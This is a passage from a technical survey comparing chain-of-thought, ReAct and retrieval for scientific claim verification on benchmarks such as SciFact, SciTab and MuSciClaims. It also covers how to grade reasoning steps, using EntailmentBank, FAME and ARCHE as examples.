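Earlier research also gives little reason to expect a large gain from chain-of-thought on most SciFact claims. *To CoT or not to CoT?* analyzed more than 100 papers and found large benefits mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, direct answers were almost as accurate as chain-of-thought unless the question or response contained an equals sign. Some gains may have been small because the baseline answers already included reasoning. Claims that require calculation, such as those about hazard ratios, should still be scored separately.

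### What a report must state

The right-hand column gives an example for a test on SciFact.

| Setting | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, and reasoning mode or effort | The same version at low and high effort in every condition |
| Direct answer | Exact wording, whether requested or forced, and how many replies were long | "Give only the label", with the share of replies over 16 tokens |
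| Chain-of-thought | Exact wording, and the number and source of exemplars | No exemplars, or the same training claims for every method |
| Voting | Number of chains, temperature and rule for ties | 21 chains at temperature 0.7, with ties counted as "neither" |
| Corpus | Size, passage length and whether titles are included | All 5,183 abstracts, whole, with titles |
| Retriever | Name, number of passages and recall at that number | BM25 with 5 and with 20 abstracts |
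| ReAct | Available actions, what they return, step limit and what happens at the limit | Search and finish, five abstracts per search, at most five steps, no answer counted as wrong |
| Budget | Average calls and tokens per claim, including hidden reasoning | Measured use for each method, not just the limit |
| Answer extraction | The rule, and how many replies it couldn't read | One rule for all methods, with unreadable replies reported separately |
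| Prompt development | Claims used and number of versions tried | 20 versions per method, all tested on the same training claims |
| Uncertainty | Number of runs, and how many answers each method corrected or spoiled | Five runs, with a paired comparison on the same claims |

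## What the methods gain when a model checks scientific claims

No study seems to have run chain-of-thought, ReAct and retrieval on SciFact under one protocol, so nobody can rank the three methods there yet. Of the partial comparisons published, one varies the search on SciFact but leaves out chain-of-thought, another trains a small model with and without reasoning, and others test reasoning on claims about figures, tables and clinical trials. These studies use different inputs and measures, so comparing their scores won't show which method works best on SciFact.

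In several of them, reasoning and search also change how readily a model accepts a claim or answers "neither". This can raise or lower its accuracy even if it judges the evidence no better.

### What trained systems reached without written reasoning

Eleven teams entered the 2021 competition on SciFact, known as SciVer. Wadden and Lo report that the best sentence-level F1 rose to 63.4, from 39.5 for the baseline VeriSci. The winner on that measure, VerT5erini, kept VeriSci's three stages but used T5, a language model with 3 billion parameters, in each of them. Pradeep, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific Claim Verification with VERT5ERINI*, tested the stages separately on the development claims:

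| Stage | Measure | Baseline | VerT5erini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding abstracts | Recall in the top three | 69.4 | 86.1 |
| Choosing sentences | F1 | 72.1 | 76.1 |
| Labeling, "supports" | F1 | 86.5 | 90.7 |
| Labeling, "refutes" | F1 | 71.2 | 84.9 |

More than half of the retrieval gain came from replacing TF-IDF with BM25, another word-matching formula, which alone brought recall to 79.9. In labeling, the larger model helped most with refuted claims, without writing any reasoning. Its overall label F1 was 88.2 with gold evidence. That score would be hard for a prompted model to match, although VerT5erini had the advantage of training on SciFact's labels. MultiVerS, a later trained system, did even better.

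In *SciClaimHunt*, Kumar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested a form of retrieval augmentation in which a second model summarizes the retrieved passages before the verifier reads them. They trained verifiers on claims generated from research papers and tested them on 1,293 SciFact examples, all labeled "supports" or "refutes". The summaries lowered the accuracy of BERT, an older language model, from 72.8% to 69.6%, and that of its successor RoBERTa from 72.8% to 71.3%. On SciFact-Open, they lowered BERT's accuracy by 8 points and RoBERTa's by 1. A Llama model that saw only summaries scored 79.2% on SciFact, compared with 64.2% for always answering "supports". No version of the Llama model read the passages themselves, so we can't tell whether the summaries helped it.

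The SciFact figures need some caution. BERT and RoBERTa have identical scores on all three published measures when they read the passages, possibly because of a copying error. The study's best SciFact accuracy, 82.3% for a model that represents the whole text as a graph, can't be right as printed, because accuracy on a two-label test always lies between the F1 scores of the two labels, and here both are higher (84.7 and 84.1).

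### What searching adds on SciFact

*Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers* (Saqlain, 2026) comes closest to testing the methods together. It ran two small Gemini models on 100 SciFact development claims under four conditions. In the first, the model answered from memory. In the second, a program sent the claim as a query to PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and gave the model the top five results. In the third, the model wrote its own queries in a ReAct-style loop, up to four per claim. In the fourth, the model received the gold abstracts.

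There was no chain-of-thought condition, and the models wrote their rationale after the label, too late to influence it.

The published accuracy combines two very different kinds of claim. The last two columns below separate them, using the published share of "neither" claims that each model recognized. Each cell lists Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite first and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite second.

| Condition | Accuracy | Correct on 64 claims with evidence | Correct on 36 "neither" claims |
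|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 55% / 59% | 53 / 53 | 2 / 6 |
| One search, claim as query | 53% / 49% | 27 / 20 | 26 / 29 |
| ReAct-style search | 62% / 62% | 50 / 47 | 12 / 15 |
| Gold abstracts | 86% / 79% | 58 / 48 | 28 / 31 |

ReAct-style search was the most accurate condition that didn't use gold abstracts. But it beat answering from memory only on "neither" claims, and did slightly worse on claims with evidence. The single search usually returned irrelevant abstracts, so the two models answered "neither" for 59% and 70% of claims. That answer was right for most of the 36 "neither" claims but wrong for more than half of the 64 claims with evidence.

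None of the differences between the first three conditions is statistically significant. With the older model, only ReAct-style search was right on 24 claims, and only the single search was right on 15. If that 9-point difference is real and the two methods keep disagreeing equally often, an experiment would need about 375 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Saqlain concludes that retrieval is the main bottleneck, because the gold abstracts raised accuracy by 24 and 17 points over the ReAct-style search. VeriSci's scores with gold abstracts also supported this conclusion. But for each Gemini model, 16 of those points come from "neither" claims. SciFact's labels cover only the cited abstract, so a model that searches all of PubMed may find another paper that settles a "neither" claim, and the scoring then counts a reasonable verdict as an error. On claims with evidence, the gold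 abstracts added eight correct answers for the older model and one for the newer. Saqlain mentions this mismatch as a limitation, but it could account for most of the gap.

The comparison also favors ReAct because the single search was weak. PubMed looks for papers containing all the words in a query, so a whole sentence rarely matches anything useful, and a misspelled word can make the search fail. The single search found a gold abstract for only 4 of the 64 claims with evidence. With their own queries, such as "chenodeoxycholic acid energy expenditure", the models found one for 12 or 13. They stopped after one search on 71% and 55% of claims. Much of the benefit may therefore come from better queries, which a single-pass system could also write, rather than from repeated searches.

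Searching most clearly improved the models' citations. When the models answered from memory, 327 of the 335 papers they cited existed, but a judge model from another developer rated only 3 of those 327 as relevant to the claim. For example, one model cited "Improving access to appointments at Laurie Pike Health Centre" to support a claim about headache and cognitive impairment. The judge rated 67% of the papers cited after ReAct-style searches as relevant. It made some mistakes in a check on 50 known cases, rejecting 4 of 25 gold abstracts, but far too few to explain the difference.

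*Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (2026) also compares answering from memory with answering after fixed or repeated searches. But its baselines follow the designs of several published systems, so they differ in more than how often they search.

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues gave every model the same five sentences per claim and report a macro-F1 of 79.4 for Qwen3 8B, 72.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and 63.9 for Mistral 7B. To make the verdicts more cautious, they then accepted "support" or "contradict" only when a smaller entailment model agreed, and otherwise answered "not enough evidence". This lowered the scores by 4.0 to 5.5 points.

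The entailment model was poorly suited to this purpose. It compared only the evidence for and against a claim, and chose a side whenever one had at least 52% of the total. It could therefore answer "not enough evidence" only when the two were almost equal, although half of the test claims had that label. The result is a reason to distrust this check, but it provides little evidence about second opinions in general.

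### Training a small model to reason

*ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) comes closest to comparing direct answers with written reasoning on SciFact, though it compares two ways of training a model, not two prompts. The researchers trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on about 24,000 claims paired with documents, each with a chain of reasoning written by GPT-4o-mini. They kept only the chains that led to the official label. They trained a second version on the same claims and labels without the reasoning.

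The task has two labels, "supported" and "not supported". The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two labels, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50. LLMAggreFact, in the table below, combines nine general fact-checking datasets.

| Model | LLMAggreFact | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, direct answer | 55.7 | not tested |
| Gemma 3 1B, chain-of-thought prompt | 51.4 | not tested |
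| Trained on labels only | 57.5 | 21.7 |
| ThinknCheck, trained on reasoning and labels | 78.1 | 64.7 |
| MiniCheck, 7B, no written reasoning | 77.4 | 50.0 |

On SciFact, the label-only model scores 21.7, which is 43 points below ThinknCheck, the model trained with reasoning. Rao and colleagues take the score as confirmation that reasoning drives generalization, but a fault in the label-only model or its scoring would produce the same gap. A score of 21.7 is far below what random guessing would achieve. If the model gave a valid answer every time, reversing all its answers would score 78.3, well above ThinknCheck, so it must have been picking up some signal and applying it backward. Alternatively, many of its answers may have been in a format that the scoring program couldn't read.

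The results on LLMAggreFact are easier to interpret, and the gap there is 20.6 points, but the label-only version may be an unusually weak baseline. Training on 24,000 examples improved it by only 1.8 points, while AlignScore, a verifier about a third of its size that writes no reasoning, scores 70.4. A small model can reach 78 by writing out its reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show that written reasoning is necessary.

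ThinknCheck's own score on SciFact is also modest. Adding 614 SciFact examples with reasoning, along with some arithmetic problems, raised the score only from 64.7 to 66.4. The model's most common error on SciFact, at 41% of the total, was being too cautious and rejecting claims that the abstract supported.

The chain-of-thought prompt lowered the untrained Gemma model's score by 4.3 points. A model this small may need to learn to reason about evidence before prompting it to do so can help. Rao and colleagues tested only one such prompt, though, and not on SciFact.

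Longer reasoning wasn't always better for ThinknCheck either. Its most accurate answers on LLMAggreFact were those with medium-length reasoning. When its reasoning was short, the model tended to accept claims that shared words with the document, and when it was very long, the model tended to reject too many claims. Harder claims probably lead to longer reasoning, so cutting it short wouldn't necessarily make the answers more accurate.

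### Claims about figures

MuSciClaims tests models that read images as well as text. Lal, Kashi and colleagues (2025), in *MuSciClaims*, took 505 claims about figures from papers in physics, chemistry and biology. They altered each one so that its figure contradicted it, for example by changing "high concentration" to "low concentration", and also paired each original claim with an unrelated figure from the same paper. This gave 1,515 items, split equally among the three labels. Most of the models answered once with only a verdict and once with reasoning first. The table gives macro-F1:

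| Model | Chemistry: verdict only | Chemistry: reasoning first | Biology: verdict only | Biology: reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The first two are commercial models and the last two are open. With only 309 chemistry items, each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points. Sonnet's gain of 5 points could therefore be chance, but the losses of 11 to 16 points are too large to be due to chance.

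Across all three fields, reasoning before answering raised the share of supported claims that InternVL3 accepted from 79% to 91%, but cut the share of contradicted claims that it caught from 64% to 30%. Writing out its reasoning seems to have made the model more likely to agree with a claim. With reasoning, GPT-4o accepted slightly fewer supported claims and recognized 61% of the unrelated figures, up from 46%. Lal and colleagues suggest that training had taught the open models to describe images rather than reason about them.

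All these models are now old. The two reasoning models tested, o3 and o4-mini, had the highest overall score, 0.72, but they had no verdict-only condition, so we can't tell how much of that score came from reasoning.

An extra reasoning step can also lower scores. Many of the figures have several panels, and Lal and colleagues asked four models to name the relevant panels before reasoning about the biology claims. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.56 to 0.47, while Sonnet's and InternVL3's stayed the same. The models often included irrelevant panels. On a sample of 101 items, they did better when given only the correct panels than when given the whole figure. This difference is similar to that between searching for an abstract and being given it.

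### Claims about tables

The most direct comparison of prompting methods uses tables. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* describes tests of six models with direct answers, chain-of-thought, ReAct and CodeAct, a similar loop in which the model writes and runs Python code. ReAct here queries the given table in the database language SQL and doesn't search for evidence, so the test is about tools for reading and calculation, not retrieval. These are the accuracies on the 429 test claims of SciTab, before any tuning of the instructions:

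| Model | Direct | Chain-of-thought | ReAct | CodeAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.7 | 64.3 | 61.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.9 | 66.4 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 48.3 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma3-27B | 53.6 | 62.2 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.3 | 62.9 | 55.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 63.4 |

Chain-of-thought scored highest with all six models, beating direct answers by 4.2 to 13.5 points. Some of the individual differences could be due to chance, but a gain for every model is fairly strong evidence that reasoning helps on these claims. Many of the claims require comparing several numbers, and broader research on chain-of-thought also finds its largest benefits in calculation.

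The ranking was different on the other datasets. On 400 claims about Wikipedia tables, GPT-4o scored 73.2% with direct answers, 87.8% with chain-of-thought and 90.0% with ReAct. On 180 public health claims, it scored 90.6% with direct answers and 87.8% with chain-of-thought, a difference of five claims.

Failed tool calls probably limited ReAct's accuracy on SciTab. Qwen3-32B used the SQL tool on about 90% of claims, but only 42% of its calls ran successfully. The automatic tuning that raised its accuracy also cut its use of the tool to 35% of claims. The model seems to have gained by reading the table directly when that was enough.

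The study also includes a close reading of 50 SciTab claims, on which Qwen3-32B was right 78% of the time with tuned ReAct and 70% with tuned chain-of-thought. On all 429 claims, the same instructions gave 61.5% for ReAct and 68.8% for chain-of-thought, so the sample isn't representative, but it is still useful for identifying kinds of error. Chain-of-thought often treated a lower error rate as a worse result, which resembles the errors of direction on SciFact. When a claim contained several comparisons, ReAct was better at checking every part.

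### Claims that are only partly true

*Explainable Claim Verification via Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) presents FOLK, which uses first-order logic to break a claim into smaller ones and checks each against outside knowledge. The paper compares FOLK on SciFact-Open with chain-of-thought and with Self-Ask, in which the model asks and answers its own follow-up questions. FOLK needs only four to six worked examples and no training. Three annotators preferred its explanations to those of the baselines, but a clear explanation can still lead to the wrong verdict. FOLK adds both logic and outside knowledge to plain chain-of-thought, so higher accuracy alone wouldn't show which one helped.

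A medical claim verifier that Vladika and colleagues described in 2025 is closer to ReAct, because it generates follow-up questions and searches repeatedly before giving a verdict. It too changes the reasoning and the evidence together, so its results apply to the whole system rather than to either part alone.

Whether splitting a claim helps depends partly on how the benchmark's false claims are made. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) point out that most benchmarks create a false claim by changing its most prominent part, such as a number or the direction of a trend. A model can reject such a claim by checking only that part. SciFact's refuted claims are similar, since most reverse a single finding.

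To expose this shortcut, they built "compositionally infeasible" claims, in which the prominent part is true and a less prominent part is false. For example, one breast cancer trial admitted only Japanese women with a certain type of tumor larger than 2 cm. The claim built from it describes the tumor correctly but says that women are eligible "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background".

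GPT-5-mini wrote these claims in three steps. It first listed facts from the source, then worked out how the facts relate and what they imply, and finally corrupted one of the relations or implications while leaving the facts alone. One of the researchers checked the results and kept about 85%, which left roughly 200 claims for each of three datasets. The datasets cover clinical trials, scientific tables and charts, but not SciFact. These are the results on clinical trials:

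| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | Constructed false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| o4-mini | 86.1% | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1% | 86.6% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 91.6% | 86.2% |

All eight commercial models in the main test rejected fewer of the constructed claims than of the ordinary ones on all three datasets. The largest drop was 26.7 points, for Gemini 3.0 Flash on charts. Built-in reasoning doesn't prevent the problem, since o4-mini, a reasoning model, dropped by 11 to 24 points. GPT-5.4 dropped by only 2 to 5 points, and its 2-point drop, on tables, is within sampling error. Stronger models may therefore be less prone to the problem, although GPT-5.4 also accepted fewer true claims than o4-mini in the same results.

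Liu and colleagues then tried to make Gemini 3.0 Flash more thorough. In one prompt, they instructed it to accept a claim only if the evidence explicitly supported every part. In another, they also had it list the parts and check them one at a time. With both prompts, it rejected more of the constructed claims, but also more of the true ones. More lenient prompts had the opposite effect. The results all lay along a single trade-off curve, as did the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no special prompt. This suggests that the prompts changed how much support the model required, but did not make it better at telling true claims from false ones.

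A further experiment tested which step fails. Giving the models a list of the relevant facts didn't consistently help, so they weren't simply overlooking the evidence. Explaining how the facts fit together helped somewhat. Adding the conclusions that follow from them brought scores close to perfect on trials and tables, but this left the model little to do beyond comparing the claim with the answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that models have trouble combining facts. That fits the overall pattern but not their trial example, where a reader can reject the claim after finding the single line that limits the trial to Japanese women. Some of the constructed claims may therefore test thoroughness more than multi-step reasoning.

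If a new prompt or further training raises a model's accuracy on false claims, an evaluator should check how many true claims the model now rejects. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of this kind, it rejected more claims of every sort, and its reasoning did not improve in quality.

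## Checking the reasoning steps as well as the answer

A right answer can rest on unsound reasoning, so testing whether a method improves reasoning requires grading the steps too. People who have done this on EntailmentBank's questions found far fewer sound explanations than right answers.

### Three things to check in a chain

The first is fact validity, or whether the starting facts are true. *Entailer* (2022) gives the example of a machine-written argument that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is false.

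A reasoning step is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. One system started from two true facts, that planting trees has a positive impact on an environment and that negative is the opposite of positive, and drew the invalid conclusion that planting a tree has a negative impact.

The last check is whether the final conclusion supports the chosen answer. Another chain concluded that granite can be used to study the history of rocks, but the answer was about the history of organisms.

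Many steps are neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) discusses an argument that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. Its premises are that the canyon's landscape has changed by becoming wider, that erosion can change a landscape, and that the canyon is a landscape. All three are true, but they don't include the claim that erosion widened the canyon. The argument got 2 out of 5 for sufficiency, a rating of whether the premises give enough reason to believe the conclusion.

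Graders also need a rule for steps that build on an earlier error. Suppose a model miscopies 2/5 as 3/5 and then does its algebra correctly. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) counts the later steps as unsound because they rest on the mistake. A grader who checks only whether each step follows from the previous one would pass them. Either rule can be useful, but they give the same chain different scores.

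Scores for single steps also look better than scores for whole explanations. If each step in a five-step chain independently has a 90% chance of being valid, the whole chain has only a 59% chance of being valid (0.9⁵).

### Right answers with faulty steps

Chain-of-thought seems to help models reach the right verdict on EntailmentBank. *From Complex to Simple* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) turned the dataset into a yes-or-no task in which a model decides whether a set of facts proves a statement. GPT-3.5 got 84.2% right with a standard prompt and 92.5% with chain-of-thought. On the math problems of GSM8K, chain-of-thought raised its accuracy from 17.0% to 60.3%. That is a much larger gain in percentage points, but chain-of-thought removed just over half of the errors in both cases. These scores measure only whether the verdicts were right. The unprovable statements came from other questions,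 so some may have been easy to spot because their topic didn't match the facts.

Hong and colleagues' 2023 study, which introduced a system called FAME, evaluated the reasoning steps. Three students graded the explanations that four systems gave for their chosen answers to 50 questions drawn at random from the EntailmentBankQA test set. An explanation counted as wholly sound only if it passed three checks throughout.

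| System | Facts true | Steps valid | Conclusion supports the answer | Wholly sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with chain-of-thought | 100% | 23.2% | 72% | 2 of 50 |
| ChatGPT | 100% | 38.3% | 52% | 7 of 50 |
| Entailer | 72.8% | 48.0% | 82% | 12 of 50 |
| FAME | 100% | 66.0% | 82% | 23 of 50 |

GPT-3 answered 86% of questions correctly and ChatGPT 92%. The paper doesn't specify whether these figures cover the 50 graded questions or all 340 in the test set. They equal exactly 43 and 46 out of 50, but could also be rounded percentages of 340. If they cover the 50, at least 39 of ChatGPT's 46 correct answers came with a faulty explanation, and the 95% interval for its accuracy is about 81% to 97%. Either way, the gap between correct answers and sound explanations is far too large to be due to chance.

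These results show how well two language models from 2022 could build a strict argument from a fixed list of facts. The models might have done better with free-form reasoning, so the 62% of ChatGPT's reasoning marked invalid should not be taken as the rate for its ordinary reasoning. Both models had to build a tree from 25 facts that a program had retrieved for them, which also explains why all their facts were true. The program searched only once, while FAME could search again. If a needed fact was missing, a model might still know the answer but have no valid way to reach it from the list. The students also marked a step as invalid if it only repeated a premise, which is useless but harmless.

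Choosing the facts was probably part of the difficulty. *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge* (2024) reports that when EntailmentBank's facts were mixed with distractors, a language model selected most of the needed facts but also many irrelevant ones, because it relied on shared keywords.

### How FAME builds and chooses a tree

FAME turns each answer option into a statement and tries to prove all of them. A model called the controller repeatedly picks one of three actions:

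- **Retrieve:** search the corpus, using the statement or any fact or conclusion at hand as the query. The system keeps up to 25 candidate premises.
- **Entail:** combine chosen premises into a new conclusion, which a separate model writes.
- **End:** stop, and declare the statement proved or unproved.

A verifier scores the tree as it grows. It estimates how likely each conclusion is to follow from its premises and averages these estimates (validity). It also judges how well the latest conclusion supports the statement, by similarity of meaning and by entailment (faithfulness). The score is

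V = (validity + faithfulness) / 2

One question asks how long the Moon takes to go around the Earth. For the option "7 days", FAME combined the facts that an orbit takes one month and that a week has 7 days, and concluded that an orbit takes 7 days. This conclusion matches the option, so faithfulness is 1.00, but validity is only 0.001, and V is about 0.50. For "30 days", it used the fact that a month has 28 to 31 days, which gave both a validity and a V of 0.99. The final score for each option averages V with the controller's probability that the statement is proved, and came to 0.25 for 7 days and 0.96 for 30 days.

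The best next step isn't always the one that looks best at the time, so FAME looks ahead with a method from game-playing programs, Monte-Carlo tree search. It tries out up to 30 actions per option, and at each point picks the action with the highest value of

Q + 0.2 × P × √(visits to all actions here) / (1 + visits to this action)

Q reflects the best scores that the action has led to so far, and P is the controller's initial estimate. The second term favors promising actions that the search has seldom tried.

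On the 187 development questions, this search reached 67.7% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for a simpler beam search and 59.1% for always taking the controller's first choice. The lead over beam search is six or seven questions, too few to be sure the difference is real. The verifier had a larger effect, since removing its validity score lowered accuracy by 6.7 points and removing its faithfulness score lowered it by 14.8 points. Answer accuracy therefore depended less on whether the steps were valid than on whether the conclusion matched the option, which is another reason to grade the steps directly.

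FAME answered 67.1% of the full test set correctly, about 25 points below ChatGPT, and fewer than half of its graded explanations were sound. But its explanations were sound about three times as often as ChatGPT's, and the 95% intervals for the two systems (33% to 60% and 7% to 26%) don't overlap. FAME would therefore be more useful to someone who needs an argument to check, though a student who only wants the answer would do better with ChatGPT.

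Hong and colleagues also examined 50 of FAME's wrong answers. Invalid reasoning steps caused 40% of them, and in 28% the conclusion didn't support the answer option. In the other 32%, the system misstated the question before any reasoning began. For example, it turned a question about why *sound* travels faster in saltwater into the statement that saltwater is likely to travel faster than freshwater.

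### Selection-Inference and the trained tree builders

FAME builds on an earlier method, Selection-Inference, in which one model selects facts and another draws a conclusion from them, over and over. Creswell and Shanahan extended it in their work on faithful reasoning. They added a "halter", a model that decides when the chain is complete and gives the answer, and a search over several possible chains. These are the accuracies on EntailmentBankQA:

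| System | Gold facts only | Gold facts with distractors | Full corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-Inference with halter | 72.4% | 55.9% | not tested |
| The same, with search | 83.2% | 72.9% | not tested |
| FAME | 91.5% | 78.2% | 67.1% |

Searching over chains added 17 points with distractors and 11 without, which makes sense because distractors create more chances to take a wrong step. FAME's 5.3-point lead in the distractor column could be due to chance on 340 questions. Every system's score in the first column is inflated, because the gold facts hint at the right option.

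Other systems are given the right answer and only have to explain it. EntailmentWriter, the baseline of Dalvi and colleagues, writes the whole tree in one pass. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *METGEN* that nothing in this design prevents steps that are invalid or that repeat a premise. Their system uses separate modules for three kinds of inference (substitution, conjunction and if-then) that together cover over 90% of EntailmentBank's steps. IRGR alternates between retrieving facts and writing steps. The table gives results on the hardest task, in which facts are retrieved from the full corpus. Its EntailmentWriter results come from a smaller version than the one that got 2.9% of trees perfect.

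| System | Leaves (F1) | Steps (F1) | Perfect trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter | 35.7 | 6.1 | 2.4% |
| MetGen | 34.8 | 9.8 | 8.6% |
| NLProofS | 43.2 | 11.2 | 6.9% |
| IRGR | 45.6 | 16.1 | 11.5% |
| FAME | 43.4 | 16.6 | 11.9% |

IRGR and FAME are effectively tied. Their scores differ by 0.4 points, or one or two trees out of 340, and FAME's score varied by about as much between runs. The rise from 2.4% to over 11%, or from about 8 correct trees to about 40, is a real improvement. Part of it came from better proof writing alone. NLProofS, the system in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (2022), used the same retrieved facts as EntailmentWriter but produced nearly three times as many correct trees.

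These percentages are a poor measure of how many trees a reader would accept, because a tree counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. People judged 46% of FAME's trees for the 50 sampled questions to be sound, but those trees came from the question-answering version of the task.

### Reasoning trees from research articles

There seem to be no published EntailmentBank scores for models from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer test, in *ARCHE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses harder material. It gave ten models the introductions of 70 articles published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, along with points extracted from the abstracts of the papers they cite. The models had to lay out the argument for each article's main idea as a tree and label every step as deduction (applying a rule to a case), induction (generalizing from cases) or abduction (explaining an observation).

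The two scores are the share of steps that are correct and the share of the article's core concepts that appear in those correct steps. The last column gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the three types of inference, excluding steps with an invalid format, such as a deduction without a rule.

| Model | Correct steps | Core concepts covered | Correct among well-formed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
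| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 41.4% | 54.1% | 56–73% |
| o3 | 35.6% | 60.5% | 40–57% |
| Grok 3 | 33.1% | 53.8% | 74–87% |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 24.2% | 69.7% | 42–59% |
| GPT-4o | 15.8% | 24.3% | 57–63% |

No model got half of its steps right. Li and colleagues conclude that the models "still lack a genuine grasp of reasoning itself", but the last column suggests a narrower problem. Dividing the first column by the last suggests that only about 40% of Grok 3's steps, and about a quarter of GPT-4o's, were well formed. Most of Grok 3's errors were therefore in notation, and its inferences were usually acceptable. Most of o3's steps had the right form, but half or more of those didn't follow logically. Because the first column combines both kinds of error, ranking the models by it would make o3 look like a better reasoner than Grok 3.

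The instructions may have lowered the models' scores. According to the prompt, printed in an earlier version of the paper, *ARCHE* (2025), more nodes will earn a higher score, but every extra wrong step lowers the share of correct ones. Grok 4 wrote 20.1 steps per article, of which 4.9 were correct, while o3 got the same number right with 11.7. There is no score for human experts, so it's unclear how well a scientist would do under the same rules.

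In 2026, newer and stronger models still occasionally got single steps wrong, at least in formal logic. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* describes GPT-5.2 starting from the premise that B is true if and only if A is. The model correctly concluded that B implies A, but it cited the rule for concluding that A implies B. This step counts as invalid if the grader checks the justification, but not if the grader checks only the conclusion.

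### How reliable are the graders?

Human judgment is the usual standard for evaluating reasoning steps, but annotators often disagree. Weir and colleagues had pairs of annotators judge about 1,000 arguments written by ChatGPT and GPT-4, using a list of more than 30 conditions. The annotators still disagreed on 21% of the arguments. In two older datasets, whose annotators had only general instructions, the figures were 30% and 39%. A detailed rubric makes grading more consistent, but also stricter. Only 27% of the arguments passed, partly because some were deliberately written to support wrong answers.

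Matching a tree to a reference takes little effort and is repeatable, but it rejects valid trees that differ from the reference. The reference can also be faulty. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, checked 386 human-written derivations from the logic dataset P-FOLIO by translating each step into formal logic and running a solver. Only 202 (52%) passed. Most of the failed steps had citation errors. Of the 230 steps that didn't follow from the premises the annotator had listed, 191 did follow from the full set of premises. The researchers read the other 39 and attributed 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to their own translation and 7 to the dataset's annotations. These are logic puzzles, so the rate for EntailmentBank may differ, but a mismatch with a reference is weak evidence that a step is wrong.

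ARCHE judges reasoning steps by a majority vote of three language models, which are also among the ten models it evaluates. The panel agreed with human labels more than 88% of the time. That sample included as many split votes as unanimous ones, so the panel's accuracy on typical steps may be higher. Still, errors of this size shrink the differences between models. If the panel is wrong on 12% of both valid and invalid steps, a model whose steps are 87% valid will score only 78%.

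A single small judge is much less reliable. On PRMBench, a test of finding faulty steps, GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 0.64 when it read the whole chain at once. ARES (You et al.) tries to improve on this by judging each step using only earlier statements that have themselves passed. When the judge is unsure about a statement, ARES keeps it in some random trials and drops it in others, then averages the results. On long artificial chains, where one early error spoils everything after it, ARES scored 27.6 points higher than the next best method. On PRMBench it was no better than the judge reading the whole chain at once. For a ten-step chain, about 300 trials are guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to bring the estimate within 0.1 of the judge's average over endless trials. The guarantee doesn't protect against errors by the judge itself.

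Logic solvers don't make errors of inference, but they depend on a translation into logic, and scientific prose is hard to translate. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, had a language model translate chains of thought and add any unstated premises, which a solver then checked. The share of right answers among chains that passed and failed can be calculated from the published figures:

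| Dataset | Chains that passed | Right answers if passed | Right answers if failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (artificial rules) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |

A pass is a strong sign that the answer is right on artificial rules, but it is almost no guide to the answer on biomedical questions, where three chains in four fail. This is probably because many sound biomedical chains fail once translated, although a model may also reach right answers to these questions without sound reasoning.

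For a test on scientific text, the most defensible approach is to have a model or panel grade most of the steps and two people independently grade a random sample. The report can then include how often the two people disagreed with each other and with the model or panel.

### Was this the reasoning the model used?

A model may not have used its written chain to reach its answer, even if the chain passes every check. It can reach an answer first and then generate an argument for it. ChatGPT's results suggest that something like this is common. It answered 92% of the questions correctly, but only 38% of its steps were valid, and it could hardly have been so accurate if it had relied on those steps.

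Selection-Inference and FAME reduce the problem by calculating the answer from the chain. In Creswell and Shanahan's design, the inference model receives only the selected facts, so it can't go directly from the question to the answer. But the model that selects the facts does receive the question, and may select facts that lead to an answer it is already biased toward. Similarly, the model that generates FAME's conclusions receives the statement to be proved, which biases the conclusions toward that statement. In the Moon example, this bias led FAME to generate the conclusion that an orbit takes 7 days. FAME avoided choosing that option only because the verifier rated the step as invalid and the controller classified the statement as unproved. The visible tree therefore determines the answer, but it doesn't show why the neural networks built that tree or scored it highly.

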